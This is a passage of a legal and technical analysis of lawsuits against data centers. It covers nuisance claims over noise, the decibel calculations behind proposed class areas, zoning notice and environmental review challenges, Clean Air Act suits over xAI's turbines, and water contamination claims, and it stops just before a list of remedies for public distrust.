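A public nuisance interferes with a right that the whole community shares. Local officials often bring these claims, and a private plaintiff generally has to show a different kind of harm from everyone else's. This is a problem for lawyers who represent thousands of residents, because similar complaints make it harder to show that any one resident's harm is different. Many courts avoid this problem by treating interference with a person's own home as special harm.

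A negligence claim depends on whether the company failed to take reasonable care and caused harm as a result, while a private nuisance claim depends mainly on what the neighbor had to put up with. A company could defeat a negligence claim by showing that it installed sensible noise barriers, and still lose on nuisance if the noise keeps people awake. Some residents also claim negligence per se, which uses the violation of a law, such as a noise ordinance, as proof of carelessness.

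Residents who win a nuisance suit may receive compensation while the noise continues. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), New York's highest court agreed that a cement plant was a nuisance but let it keep operating if its owner paid the neighbors $185,000 for permanent damage. The owner had invested more than $45 million in the plant. The owner of a data center worth billions would cite that case, although courts in other states don't have to follow it.

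### Why a permit does not settle the question

A planning commission uses drawings and forecasts to decide whether a site may hold a data center, not whether the finished building's fans keep a particular family awake. Courts therefore generally treat compliance with permits and zoning as evidence that a company acted reasonably, but other evidence can outweigh it. A permit probably helps more against a public nuisance claim than against a private one, because a judge may hesitate to find that something the government specifically authorized violates the public's rights.

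WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Court*, a survey of the new lawsuits, suggests that defendants cite their permits, their compliance with noise standards, and any noise controls that officials required after public comment. Nobody knows yet how much these defenses will help, because WilmerHale found no noise suit against a data center that had reached summary judgment or trial. In the closest comparable case, a Texas court refused to dismiss residents' nuisance claims against a cryptocurrency mine. The ruling let the residents start gathering evidence but did not decide who was right.

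Defendants can also argue that a plaintiff "came to the nuisance" by moving next to an existing facility. In most states this argument weakens a claim but doesn't automatically defeat it, and it helps little where the houses were there first. Greg Pirio had lived in Sterling, Virginia, for about a decade before the developer Vantage proposed a data center 200 yards from his home. Zoning allowed Vantage to build there by right, so its original plan needed no public hearing.

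A missing permit can hurt a defendant more than a valid permit helps. In September 2026, New Jersey regulators fined DataOne, the owner of a data center campus in Vineland, more than $1 million for running 62 gas generators without permits. DataOne can't easily cite state approval in court as evidence that those generators were reasonable.

### Liskow's forecast and the suits that followed

Liskow expected neighbors to bring nuisance claims before toxic exposure claims. Complaints about noise, light, trucks, vibration and exhaust are fairly easy to plead, and they win sympathy. The firm also considers them hard to disprove because people vary so much in what bothers them. A toxic exposure claim, by contrast, usually needs experts to link a chemical to an illness.

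One suit that fits Liskow's prediction was already in court when the firm published it. Austin Newsom lives and runs a boat repair business across the road from a ten-building Amazon campus under construction in Louisa County, Virginia. He sued in August 2025, according to News From The States' *Brown water, dust and loud noises* (2026). Business Law Today's *Emerging Data Center Litigation* dates the federal case to September 15, so Amazon may have moved it from state court. Newsom says the work turned his well water brown, covered the road with mud and dust, lit up his children's bedroom at night and cracked his foundation.

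Amazon argued that the brown water, noise, poor air and light were each "insubstantial" and that the whole nuisance claim should therefore fail. Judge Jasmine Yoon let the claim proceed. She did not decide whether Amazon caused the damage, because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. She dismissed Newsom's separate claim for an injunction, but only because he can ask for the same order as part of the nuisance claim. The court scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, and no later ruling had been found by early December.

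The New Jersey class action of May 26, 2026, is closer to what Liskow had in mind. Residents near the Vineland data center sued for private nuisance, public nuisance and negligence over its diesel generators and cooling equipment. They alleged that noise could exceed 48 to 60 dBA, while the state's nighttime limit is 50 dBA. Their proposed class includes every homeowner and renter within a mile. They also cited a notice of violation from the county health department as proof that the operator knew about the problem, according to Crowell & Moring's *Data Centers in the Crosshairs* (2026).

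The case lasted less than a month, and the court never considered the noise complaint. On June 12 the court asked whether it had jurisdiction, because the residents had not properly stated which states the defendant, a limited liability company, was a citizen of. They withdrew the suit a week later and kept the right to refile. On December 2, three homeowners with different lawyers filed a broader suit over the same campus against DataOne, Nebius and Microsoft. Nebius, a cloud provider, sells the computing power, and Microsoft is paying more than $17 billion for it. Two earlier suits had named only DataOne, according to TechSpot's *Families who can't sleep near a New Jersey data center* (2026).

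Microsoft does not own or run the campus, so the residents may struggle to show that it controlled the generators. Microsoft told the broadcaster WHYY that it expects its partners to meet their legal obligations, and Nebius and DataOne declined to comment. The residents want damages and an order halting operations unless the companies can run the site without harming the neighborhood. Their lawyer, Mark Chalos of Lieff Cabraser, says the companies are seeking massive profits while "forcing the Vineland community to bear the brunt" (Lieff Cabraser, 2026).

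The Mississippi suit, filed on June 8, concerns the power plant in Southaven that supplies xAI's nearby data centers. Three residents say that its gas turbines, which increased from three to 57 in less than a year, produce noise that is "omnipresent and inescapable", according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI, SpaceX hit with class action over data center 'nuisance'* (2026). They report noise levels of up to 70 dBA and propose a class of more than 10,000 people. They allege sleep loss, tinnitus and effects on the heart, which are more serious harms than lost enjoyment of a backyard. Proving them may require the kind of medical evidence that Liskow thought the first plaintiffs would avoid.

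In July, xAI and SpaceX asked the court to dismiss several of the claims as "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. The residents replied on August 31, defending their public nuisance, negligence and emotional distress claims and calling the companies' points about jobs, AI and national security "a sideshow", according to MLex's *Mississippi residents' defends US claims over xAI data center plant* (2026). Those points are legally relevant, because courts weigh an activity's usefulness, but they don't show that the turbines had to be so loud. The motion does not appear to challenge the private nuisance claim, so the case would probably continue even if the companies won. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

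Liskow was mostly right about what neighbors would sue over. Facilities Dive counted at least half a dozen noise suits against data centers in 2026, including one against Microsoft in Wisconsin. But challenges to zoning and other approvals are still more common, according to WilmerHale, and the best-known air pollution suit came before the May class actions. Neighbors are also suing over water. In September, several homeowners sued Meta and others, accusing them of tainting the water near Meta's data center in Newton County, Georgia (Jackson and Hansen, 2026, *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water*). The claim that nuisance is hard to disprove remains untested, and it is weakest for noise, because both sides can measure it.

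### What the decibel figures mean

Decibels (dB) measure a sound's intensity on a logarithmic scale. The level in decibels is 10 × log₁₀(I/I₀), where I is the sound's intensity and I₀ is roughly the intensity of the faintest sound a person can hear. An increase of 3 dB doubles the intensity. An increase of 10 dB multiplies it by ten, which most people hear as about twice as loud. Most noise ordinances use dBA, a measurement adjusted to match human hearing, which is less sensitive to low-pitched sound.

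Sound from a small source in the open spreads over a larger area as it travels, so doubling the distance cuts the intensity to a quarter, a drop of about 6 dB. If a machine's sound level is 60 dBA at 100 meters, the level farther away is 60 − 20 × log₁₀(distance/100) dBA.

| Distance from the machine | Level |
|---|---|
| 100 meters | 60 dBA |
| 200 meters | 54 dBA |
| 316 meters | 50 dBA |
| 400 meters | 48 dBA |
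| 1,609 meters (one mile) | 36 dBA |

A figure such as "48 to 60 dBA" is of little use without a distance. In this example, it describes homes 100 to 400 meters away, and the level falls to New Jersey's night limit at 316 meters, about a fifth of a mile. Measurements from inside a data center are even less useful, because neighbors mostly hear the cooling equipment and generators outside. The figure of about 92 dBA that Duquesne University's *When the Hum Never Stops* cites from trade sources describes noise around the servers.

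Residents suing over the Markley data center in Lowell, Massachusetts, use the same 48 to 60 dBA range cited for the Vineland site, according to ClassActionU. This suggests that lawyers copied the range from one complaint to another, so it may not be a measurement of the Vineland site. The residents' own accounts could still be true, and the county inspection in Vineland supports them, but their lawyers will need local measurements to win.

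### Why the size of the class is open to dispute

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. For a class that seeks damages in federal court, the common questions must outweigh the individual ones. WilmerHale expects defendants to argue that noise, vibration and lost property value vary too much with distance, terrain and each resident's circumstances to meet that test.

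The example above shows why the argument has some force. Noise from the machine would exceed 50 dBA only at homes within 316 meters, and that circle covers about 4% of the area within a mile. The table repeats the calculation, with the same imaginary machine, for the areas residents' lawyers have proposed.

| Lawsuit | Area | Level at the edge | Share of the area above 50 dBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowell, Massachusetts | Half a mile | 42 dBA | 15% |
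| Vineland (May) and Dowagiac, Michigan | One mile | 36 dBA | 4% |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | 1.5 miles | 32 dBA | 2% |
| Vineland (December) | About three miles | 26 dBA | 0.4% |

The Lowell distance comes from *Markley Lowell Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over 'Noise Pollution'* and the Wisconsin one from News From The States. The real sites are much larger and noisier than one machine, so the levels show only how quickly sound fades, not which lawsuit's boundary is correct.

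Residents' lawyers have some good answers. Whether the company took reasonable care is a question common to everyone in the area, even if some hear much more noise than others. A court could also shrink the area, divide residents into groups by distance, or replace the circle with a map of measured noise. The 50 dBA figure is a regulatory limit, while nuisance depends on what is unreasonable in a particular place. A constant 45 dBA might go unnoticed beside a highway but disturb sleep on a quiet farm road.

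### Several machines and low-frequency hum

Two equal sources of 50 dBA together make 53 dBA, because doubling the intensity of sound adds about 3 decibels. Ten make 60 dBA. If 26 machines each produced 60 dBA at 100 meters, their combined noise would still be about 50 dBA a mile away. With 62 generators, as at Vineland, it would be 54 dBA. A one-mile class would look far more reasonable at those levels, so both sides need to know how loud each generator is.

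The same arithmetic applies when a site expands. DataOne had 16 generators running by October 2025 and 62 by June 2026. If all of them were equally loud, the noise increased by about 6 dB, the same as halving the distance to every house. On the same assumption, the growth from three to 57 turbines in Southaven would have added nearly 13 dB. A noise study that covers only the first few machines, even if accurate when written, can therefore badly understate a site's noise within a year.

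Sound also doesn't always fade at the rate the formula gives. For people living close to a long row of fans, the noise drops only about 3 dB per doubling of distance. Hills and buildings can block sound, while wind and layers of warm air can carry it much farther. One Vineland family reported a constant hum that shook their daughter's windows from about a mile away (Johnson, 2026, *"You sold us out!" Vineland residents keep fighting anyway*). In the single-machine example, the level at that house would be 36 dBA, which is hard to reconcile with shaking windows. Either the source is much stronger than in the example, or the low frequencies matter more than they count in a dBA measurement.

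Low-pitched sound loses less energy to the air and passes through walls more easily than high-pitched sound, but dBA readings largely exclude it. The dBA scale subtracts about 26 dB from a tone at 63 hertz, a deep hum, so a 70 dB hum at that frequency would measure about 44 dBA and comply with a 50 dBA limit. On the dBC scale, the same hum would measure about 69. Local governments that want to control hum should add a dBC limit, or separate limits for each frequency band, to the usual dBA limit.

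Residents near Microsoft's data center in Mount Pleasant have centered their case on the allegation that much of the noise is "low-frequency infrasound" that dBA measurements don't detect, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. The word "infrasound" may cause them trouble, because it normally means sound below about 20 hertz, which people can't hear unless it is very strong. If the residents can hear the hum, at least some of it is above that range, though their objection to dBA measurements would still be valid.

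### Reducing the noise and the liability

Liskow advises developers to study background noise, dust and traffic before they build. Suppose a meter outside a house reads 51 dBA at night, where the limit is 50. If an earlier study found 45 dBA from a nearby road, and the road is as busy as before, the data center alone produces 49.7 dBA there, which is within the limit. Without the study, the developer would have trouble proving this. WilmerHale recommends measuring again after construction to check whether the forecasts were right.

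A background study can help residents as much as the developer. If it found 35 dBA on a rural road, it would show that the same data center had made the nights about 15 dB noisier, and the owner would have paid for that proof. Residents are also collecting their own evidence. Newsom, who recorded a loud buzzing from the site at 3 a.m., told WTVR (2026) that he wanted to show the county "what they say is acceptable versus what it really is". A developer that expects heavy digging should also test nearby wells before construction, since an earlier sample could have settled much of the argument about Newsom's water.

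The two sides largely agree on how to make a data center quieter. WilmerHale lists enclosing generators and cooling equipment and placing them well away from homes. *Michigan Data Center Faces Class Action Lawsuit* reports that residents in Dowagiac say a properly run data center uses sound-absorbing materials, barriers and low-noise cooling. An enclosure that cut the noise by 10 dB would reduce it at nearby homes as much as more than tripling their distance from the source.

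They disagree about how much of this the law requires. Faegre Drinker's *Data Centers in the Crosshairs* (2026) argues that residents' lawyers are trying to raise the standard of care to the "best available" technology. The firm has a point, because negligence law requires only reasonable care. But so does Dietz, who replies that some facilities open so quickly that their operators may never have done a noise study, and so have no noise controls. Such an operator would fail even a much lower standard.

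Noise controls are harder to add once neighbors have started complaining. Microsoft said on June 18 that its engineers had taken measures to reduce the hum at Mount Pleasant. Residents sued on July 1. On July 20 the company was still working on short-term fixes, according to Microsoft's *Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter* (2026). In Sterling, Vantage moved and improved its sound panels, upgraded the turbines' exhaust louvers and installed thicker soundproofing, but Pirio told Murph that living there was still "pretty miserable".

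Vantage calls its gas turbines temporary, and DataOne says the same of its generators in Vineland. DataOne plans to replace them with quieter fuel cells, and in November it asked the state to let it run 58 of the generators full-time until then. Temporary equipment can still be a nuisance while it runs, so developers should include it in their noise studies and design its enclosures as carefully as those for permanent equipment.

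Plaintiffs can also use what a developer tells officials against it in court. Liskow advises companies to prepare the hearing record as if they will have to defend it later. It also advises them to avoid promises to neighbors that a court might enforce and graphics that would make damaging exhibits. Faegre Drinker warns that lawyers will look for gaps between what a company forecast and what residents experienced. The Vineland residents say that the planning board heard in 2024 that data centers "almost have no noise to them at all", a statement that a plaintiff's lawyer could quote to a jury.

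Liskow's advice would work against the developer if taken too far. A company that leaves out an unflattering noise map gives residents one less exhibit to use against it, but they can then argue that it hid the problem or never studied it. Submitting a forecast for the finished site, with every generator running, and explaining its uncertainties is safer. Officials can require the forecast before they vote, and residents can pay an acoustic consultant to check it.

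Crowell & Moring recommends that operators measure a data center's noise at the property line once it opens, before a plaintiff's expert does. The results can show a problem early, but an operator that finds a violation and ignores it creates evidence against itself. Faegre Drinker suggests having lawyers hire the consultants once a lawsuit looks likely, so that the company can claim the findings are confidential legal advice. This protects candid discussion inside the company, but it also keeps the results from neighbors, and the company usually can't use the helpful parts in court while withholding the rest. A routine monitoring program that publishes its readings avoids these problems.

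Both firms also tell operators to keep good records of complaints and repairs. Faegre Drinker suggests a noise complaint hotline, which is useful only if someone can act on the calls. If residents get no answer, they may complain to the health department, whose notice of violation would be much stronger evidence than a neighbor's diary. A diary is still worth keeping, with times, recordings and weather, because the operator would find it difficult to explain away a pattern that matches its own generator logs.

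Contracts and insurance can shift the cost of a claim, but they don't reduce the site's noise. The owner, equipment suppliers, operator and customer should agree in advance who pays, especially now that Microsoft has been sued over a campus it doesn't run. Operators also need to check whether their liability policies exclude noise as a form of pollution, and to tell insurers promptly about any threatened suit.

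Some neighbors may prefer to move than sue. Around Memphis, the company behind the Southaven turbines has offered to buy hundreds of nearby homes as long as the owners don't sue. For someone like Newsom, who says buyers lose interest when they learn what is being built across the street, such an offer could be worth more than years of litigation. Owners would benefit from an independent valuation based on the price before the noise began, and from legal advice on what rights they would give up by selling.

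## Preparing for environmental and land-use suits

Neighbors who sue for nuisance have to show that a data center disturbs them. Opponents can avoid that burden by showing that officials approved the project improperly, or that its owner lacks an environmental permit. They can bring such suits at almost any stage, from the first rezoning vote to years after the building opens.

### How defective notice ended Digital Gateway

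Before a county rezones land, state law usually requires it to advertise the proposal, let residents read it and hold a hearing. Opponents who sue look for a mistake in those steps. The law firm Arnold & Porter's survey of data center disputes, *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), lists incomplete notices, documents that residents could not see before the hearing, and votes held too soon after publication. A judge can rule on such a mistake without deciding whether the data center is a good idea.

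Digital Gateway, the largest project in the $64 billion estimate, failed this way. Landowners in Prince William County, Virginia, approached county board members in late 2020 about selling to data center developers. In November 2022 the board amended its comprehensive plan, which guides future land use, and in December 2023 it approved the rezonings. QTS and Compass wanted to build 22 million square feet of data centers there, next to a national battlefield. Residents and a homeowners association sued.

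A trial court found that the county had broken Virginia's notice law, and the Virginia Court of Appeals also ruled against the county in 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, the county had advertised ordinances that residents could not yet inspect and had given them too little time to respond. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026) reports that the appeals court voided the rezonings but left the plan amendment in place. The county's long-term plan still covered the project, but the developers had lost the zoning they needed to build it. QTS dropped its appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court on July 2, ending the project, according to Soisson's *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center* (2026).

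The county could easily have fixed the mistake in 2023 by making the full ordinances public, advertising again and voting some weeks later. Instead, the developers spent about two and a half years relying on an approval that turned out to be invalid. After the courts ruled, a new rezoning would have needed a vote from whoever was then on the board.

A developer should check the county's notices itself before the hearing and keep proof of when each advertisement ran and when each document became public. If something is missing, the developer should ask for a postponement. Asking is awkward when a friendly board is ready to vote yes, especially just before an election, but the developer can lose the whole project if the vote is flawed.

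Local governments and developers have several defenses that avoid the merits. WilmerHale lists standing (whether the plaintiffs have a personal stake), ripeness (whether they sued too early) and failure to exhaust (whether they skipped an administrative appeal). None of these defenses saved Digital Gateway. Governments usually do better when opponents attack the decision itself, for example as arbitrary or as spot zoning (singling out one parcel for special treatment), because judges are reluctant to second-guess elected officials on such questions.

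### The Pine Island restraining order

Many states also require officials to study a large project's environmental effects before they approve it. Opponents who challenge the study have to show that officials decided without adequate information, not that the data center will do harm.

The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (MCEA) filed four of these suits against Minnesota cities in 2025, according to Business Law Today. Its suit against Pine Island concerned Project Skyway, a $1 billion data center planned for Google. MCEA argued that the city had been unclear about what the developer would build, had not studied the effects, and had accepted a mitigation plan with no binding commitments (Batt, 2026, *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom*).

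On May 22, 2026, Judge Patrick Biren issued a temporary restraining order that stopped construction and preparatory work on the Google data center project in Minnesota while the case continued. He also refused to rule for the city and the developer, Ryan Companies, without a trial. The project had a conditional use permit, and Ryan had expected to start building on the 485-acre site in July. Ryan estimated that delays could cost it about $5 million or more, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*.

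The Pine Island council unanimously approved a settlement on October 28, a little over five months after the order. Google and Ryan must now give the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency a detailed analysis of the project's water and energy use, noise and light, and write a plan to reduce those effects. Residents will receive mailers inviting them to comment. Nobody can build until both the city and the agency approve the plan, according to MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026). MCEA's chief executive, Kathryn Hoffman, said no state agency in Minnesota had conducted such a review for a data center before.

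The settlement also benefits Ryan by leaving the city's earlier approvals in place. Ryan's senior vice president, Peter Fitzgerald, called it "a clear path forward". The timeline is uncertain, however, because either the city or the agency can refuse to approve the plan.

Ryan and Google could have provided most of this information in the first study. Residents said they learned of Google's involvement only after the council had approved that study. A study that covers a vague range of possible buildings is quick to write but easy to challenge. Developers have a better chance in court if the study states the project's maximum size and peak demand for water and power, and includes mitigation promises the city can enforce. On June 8 the Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled, in a case over a different data center, that a city had not justified its decision to skip a full environmental impact statement.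 The opinion is not binding precedent, but other Minnesota cities would be unwise to ignore it.

Opponents may also argue that a study left out part of the project. The Sierra Club is suing Wisconsin's Department of Natural Resources, and Arnold & Porter cites the case as an example of a challenge to reviews that omitted connected facilities, such as power generation. A developer can avoid much of this risk by putting the substation, power lines and generators in the same study as the data center, even if other companies will build them.

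### The lawsuits in Imperial, California

A dispute in Imperial, California, has led to several lawsuits. The City of Imperial sued Imperial County in December 2025, and Business Law Today lists the case among zoning and environmental challenges to data centers. The Sierra Club has also sued the county, claiming that it improperly exempted parts of a data center project from environmental review. California law requires that review when officials use their judgment to make a decision, but generally not for routine approvals, when they only check a plan against fixed rules. A developer relying on a routine approval should expect opponents to argue that officials had more discretion than they admitted.

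The developer Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing has filed a civil rights suit against the city in federal court, including a First Amendment claim that city officials retaliated against it. To win a retaliation claim, a developer generally has to show that it did something the Constitution protects, such as speaking publicly or petitioning the government, and that officials punished it for doing so. The city can answer that its officials opposed the project on its merits, which they are free to do.

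This suit is separate from the challenge to the county's emergency moratorium described earlier. Even if the developer won damages from the city, a judge could still find that the county had skipped a required review. The city's suit against the county also shows the risk to developers of talking only to the government that issues their permits. A neighboring government that expects traffic or noise from the project may sue, so it should see the studies early.

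### Suits over withheld records

Secrecy about a project can lead to a lawsuit of its own. Midwest Environmental Advocates sued Wisconsin's Public Service Commission in December 2025 for refusing to disclose how much electricity Meta's AI campus would use. In Festus, Missouri, residents filed a twelve-count complaint under the state's open-government law. They say officials held private briefings and released a 29-page development agreement on a Friday for a vote the following Monday.

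A court can order officials to release records, and in some states it can also void a vote that broke open-meetings rules. Developers often ask for confidentiality to protect real trade secrets or land negotiations. But a project's total demand for power and water is hard to keep secret for long, and officials who withhold those figures give opponents another legal claim.

### Why generators and turbines need air permits

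Most data centers keep diesel generators for power outages. Some also run on gas turbines, often because the grid can't supply enough power in time. Both the generators and the turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a major stationary source of air pollution. For a gas plant like the one in Southaven, Mississippi, "major" means able to emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant a year, according to the NAACP's complaint against xAI.

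The applicant must use computer modeling to show that the new source won't push the area's air pollution above federal limits. The applicant must also use the best available pollution controls, and the public can comment on the application. Areas that already exceed the limits have a separate, generally stricter program. Smaller sources may still need a state permit, for example under Michigan's rules for backup generators.

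The threshold applies to what equipment could emit, so a site can exceed it even if its generators rarely run. Suppose a site has 35 backup generators, and each could emit 8 tons of nitrogen oxides in the hours that regulators assume for emergency use. The total is 280 tons, which is over the threshold, even if monthly testing produces only a few tons. If the owner accepts an enforceable limit that halves the hours, the total falls to 140 tons and the site no longer counts as major. Adding 30 generators with the same limit in a second phase would raise the total to 260 tons, which is over the threshold again. Developers should do this calculation for the whole campus before ordering any generators.

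### What the EPA decided about temporary turbines

Turbines on trailers are a harder case because the rules for stationary sources don't apply to mobile ones. Mississippi does not require an air permit for mobile generators that operate for less than a year, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). This exemption gives developers in a hurry a reason to use them.

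The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a rule on January 15, 2026, that seemed to help those developers. According to Arnold & Porter, the rule sets looser emission standards for smaller temporary turbines and, under certain conditions, excludes turbines that meet the definition of a mobile source from the requirements for stationary sources. But *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, says the EPA ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run.

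Both descriptions can be accurate. A looser emission standard limits how much a turbine may pollute, but the owner may still need a permit to install it. The exclusion helps only if the turbine is mobile. Under an earlier federal standard, a turbine is stationary if it is not meant to move while it operates, and a stationary turbine may "be mounted on a vehicle for portability", so putting a turbine on a trailer does not by itself make it mobile under that definition.

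The EPA also now allows developers to start building the non-emitting parts of a major new source before they have the air permit. This saves time, but a developer could end up with a finished building and no right to run its generators. Arnold & Porter also warns that opponents may challenge the EPA's looser rules in court, which would leave developers who relied on them exposed.

### How a citizen suit works

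Governments do most of the enforcement under the Clean Air Act, but private parties can also enforce it through citizen suits. A plaintiff usually has to notify the federal government, the state and the alleged violator 60 days before suing. If the government is already diligently prosecuting the violation, the citizen suit can't go ahead. The notice period gives the company time to apply for a permit or shut the equipment down.

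The NAACP sent its notice about xAI's Southaven turbines on February 13, 2026, and sued 60 days later, on April 14. xAI kept the turbines running after it received the notice, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*.

An organization can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them has a personal stake in the case. One NAACP member, unnamed in the complaint, is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines. She worries about lung disease and wears earplugs at night. A couple who live five and a half miles away say they use their gazebo less and have relatives over less often. None of them has to prove that the turbines made anyone ill, so this kind of case is much easier to start than a personal injury suit.

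If the plaintiffs win, the judge can order the company to stop operating until it has a permit, require pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Penalties generally go to the US Treasury, so the neighbors benefit mainly from the order.

### The ruling on xAI's turbines

The NAACP says that xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed 27 turbines in Southaven between August and December 2025 without air permits. The turbines can together generate at least 495 MW and could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a major source. Residents are suing separately over the noise.

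xAI argues that the turbines are mobile and temporary because they sit on trailers and will each stay less than 12 months. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines would be exempt. The NAACP replies that each one weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

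In June, the Justice Department filed *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asking to join the suit as a plaintiff and have it dismissed with prejudice, so that the NAACP could not file it again. The department cited national security and submitted a Pentagon declaration in support. It also argued that a private lawsuit could not continue over the executive branch's objection. In July, it added the EPA to the motion to correct an apparent mistake, according to *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026).

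Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join in October but refused to let it end the lawsuit, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Letting the government end the case would have weakened other citizen suits too, because officials could have stopped one without showing that the company being sued had followed the law.

On October 30, Brown also denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. She rejected the company's argument that citizen suits are unconstitutional, reasoning that the plaintiffs sue on their own behalf and "are not exercising the federal government's executive power". Stan (2026) reports these rulings in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi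 gas turbines*.

The ruling rejects xAI's main defense, though a higher court could reverse it. It does not decide whether xAI broke the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out. The government had already appealed over its role in the case and asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the lawsuit. In support, xAI told the appeals court that the US military relies on its Grok chatbot for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). By early December, no decision had been reported on the pause or on the NAACP's May request for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines during the case.

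So far, state approval has not protected xAI from the lawsuit. It may still help the company argue for a lower penalty, since courts can consider good faith. The claim that the turbines are temporary also gets weaker with time. Any turbine that arrived in August 2025 and was still running a year later would have outlasted Mississippi's exemption.

Before installing trailer-mounted turbines, a developer should ask both the EPA and the state to confirm in writing whether the turbines need a permit. It should also apply for the permanent permit immediately, so that the temporary equipment has a credible end date. A valid permit covering all of the equipment is a much better defense than arguing that turbines on trailers don't need one.

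### Water claims and the Oregon settlement

Data centers that cool by evaporation can concentrate pollutants already in their water. If the incoming water contains 5 milligrams of nitrate per liter and three-quarters of that water evaporates, the nitrate stays in the remaining quarter. Its concentration rises to 20 milligrams per liter, twice the federal limit for drinking water. This wastewater could contaminate a well if someone disposes of it badly, even though the cooling system added no nitrate.

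Residents in northeastern Oregon made a claim of this kind in a proposed class action against an Amazon subsidiary. They alleged that wastewater from its data centers contributed to nitrate pollution in their groundwater, which Business Law Today describes as a county's only source of drinking water. They sued under a federal waste law that covers imminent and substantial dangers to health or the environment. Courts can order a cleanup under that law but can't award damages, so the residents added claims for negligence, trespass and private nuisance, which allow damages.

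Amazon agreed in 2026 to settle for $20.5 million and denied contributing to the groundwater contamination. The money will pay for better access to clean drinking water for class members. A federal court preliminarily approved the settlement on June 12, according to Arnold & Porter. No court found that Amazon had polluted the groundwater, and the company may have paid partly to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Residents in other states can cite the amount in negotiations but can't use the settlement as proof that data centers contaminate wells.

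Lawsuits over water can also begin before a data center uses any water for cooling. In May 2026, neighbors of a data center campus in Georgia gave notice that they intended to sue under the Clean Water Act. They say that clearing and grading more than 350 acres sent muddy stormwater off the site.

The Clean Water Act gives companies a better permit defense than nuisance law does. WilmerHale notes that, for many purposes, a company that complies with its discharge permit also complies with the act. The defense covers only what the permit covers, so a permit for cooling water would not protect a company over mud from a construction site. Neighbors could also still bring a nuisance claim.

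Besides testing nearby wells before construction, a developer should sample the water it plans to use and calculate how concentrated its wastewater will become. If it plans to send that wastewater to a public treatment plant, it should check that the plant can remove the pollutants. If the plant can't, the developer may have to pay for its own treatment or use less evaporative cooling, which can raise its electricity use. During construction, the developer should inspect the drainage after heavy rain and record any repairs.

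### Stopping construction or paying later

The four main disputes show how much a lawsuit's effect depends on when it arrives.

| Dispute | Stage of the project | Result so far | Known cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Gateway | Rezoned | Courts voided the rezonings | Loss of the project |
| Pine Island | Weeks from construction | Order stopped work; settlement requires a new review | About $5 million or more, by the developer's estimate |
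| xAI turbines | Operating | Case continues | None yet; penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation |
| Oregon nitrate | Operating | Settlement without an admission | $20.5 million |

A judge considering an early order to stop work usually weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win, whether waiting would cause harm that money can't repair, and how much the order would harm the other side. The last factor favors opponents before construction, when a delay mostly costs money. Once a data center is running, its customers depend on it, and in xAI's case so does the military. Batt points out that opponents gain little if a court finds an environmental review inadequate after the building is finished.

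On these figures, the Pine Island order looks cheaper than the Oregon settlement, and $5 million is 0.5% of the project's $1 billion price. But Ryan's estimate dates from the start of the delay, and nobody knows how long the new review will take. A halt with no end date is much harder to budget for than a settlement, particularly if the tenant can leave in the meantime.

Penalties may do little to deter a company that values speed. At the maximum rate, one continuing violation would cost xAI about $45 million a year. Spread over 495 MW, that is less than $8 per kilowatt a month, a small fraction of typical data center rents. If the judge counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would rise to about $1.2 billion a year, or more than $200 per kilowatt a month, though she could still impose much less. An order to switch off the turbines would be a bigger threat because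 the data center would lose their power.

The timing also affects what each side can get from a settlement. Ryan settled while it still had valid city approvals to protect, and MCEA could offer to end the lawsuit blocking them. QTS had already lost its zoning when it gave up, so it had little left to bargain with.

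## Winning public trust as well as permits

A developer can follow every notice rule and still leave people feeling that officials made their decision before the public heard about the project. Sanders thinks this distrust puts projects at risk even when their permits are sound.

### Sanders's argument

Residents usually first hear of a project through a notice with a hearing date. They then receive many technical documents and have a short period to comment. Few people have the time or training to work through the documents, and their local government may be understaffed. Sanders says residents often come away without clear answers about power, water, generators and noise, or about what they will get in return.

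She also thinks officials oversell the benefits. Data centers can bring tax revenue and some well-paid jobs, but often fewer jobs than people expect from such large buildings. An official who promises jobs should be able to name the positions, the qualifications they require and the training that leads to them.

In her view, residents often lose trust over enforcement. Monitoring may depend on the company's own reports, and the promised benefits may be too loosely defined to check. Residents who suspect nobody can enforce a promise assume the company will break it. If she is right, a developer gets little credit for a vague promise, even one it means to keep.

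Sanders therefore calls public trust "a risk management strategy". Her evidence for the size of the risk is the $64 billion estimate, which doesn't separate distrust from other causes of delay. She proposes four remedies:

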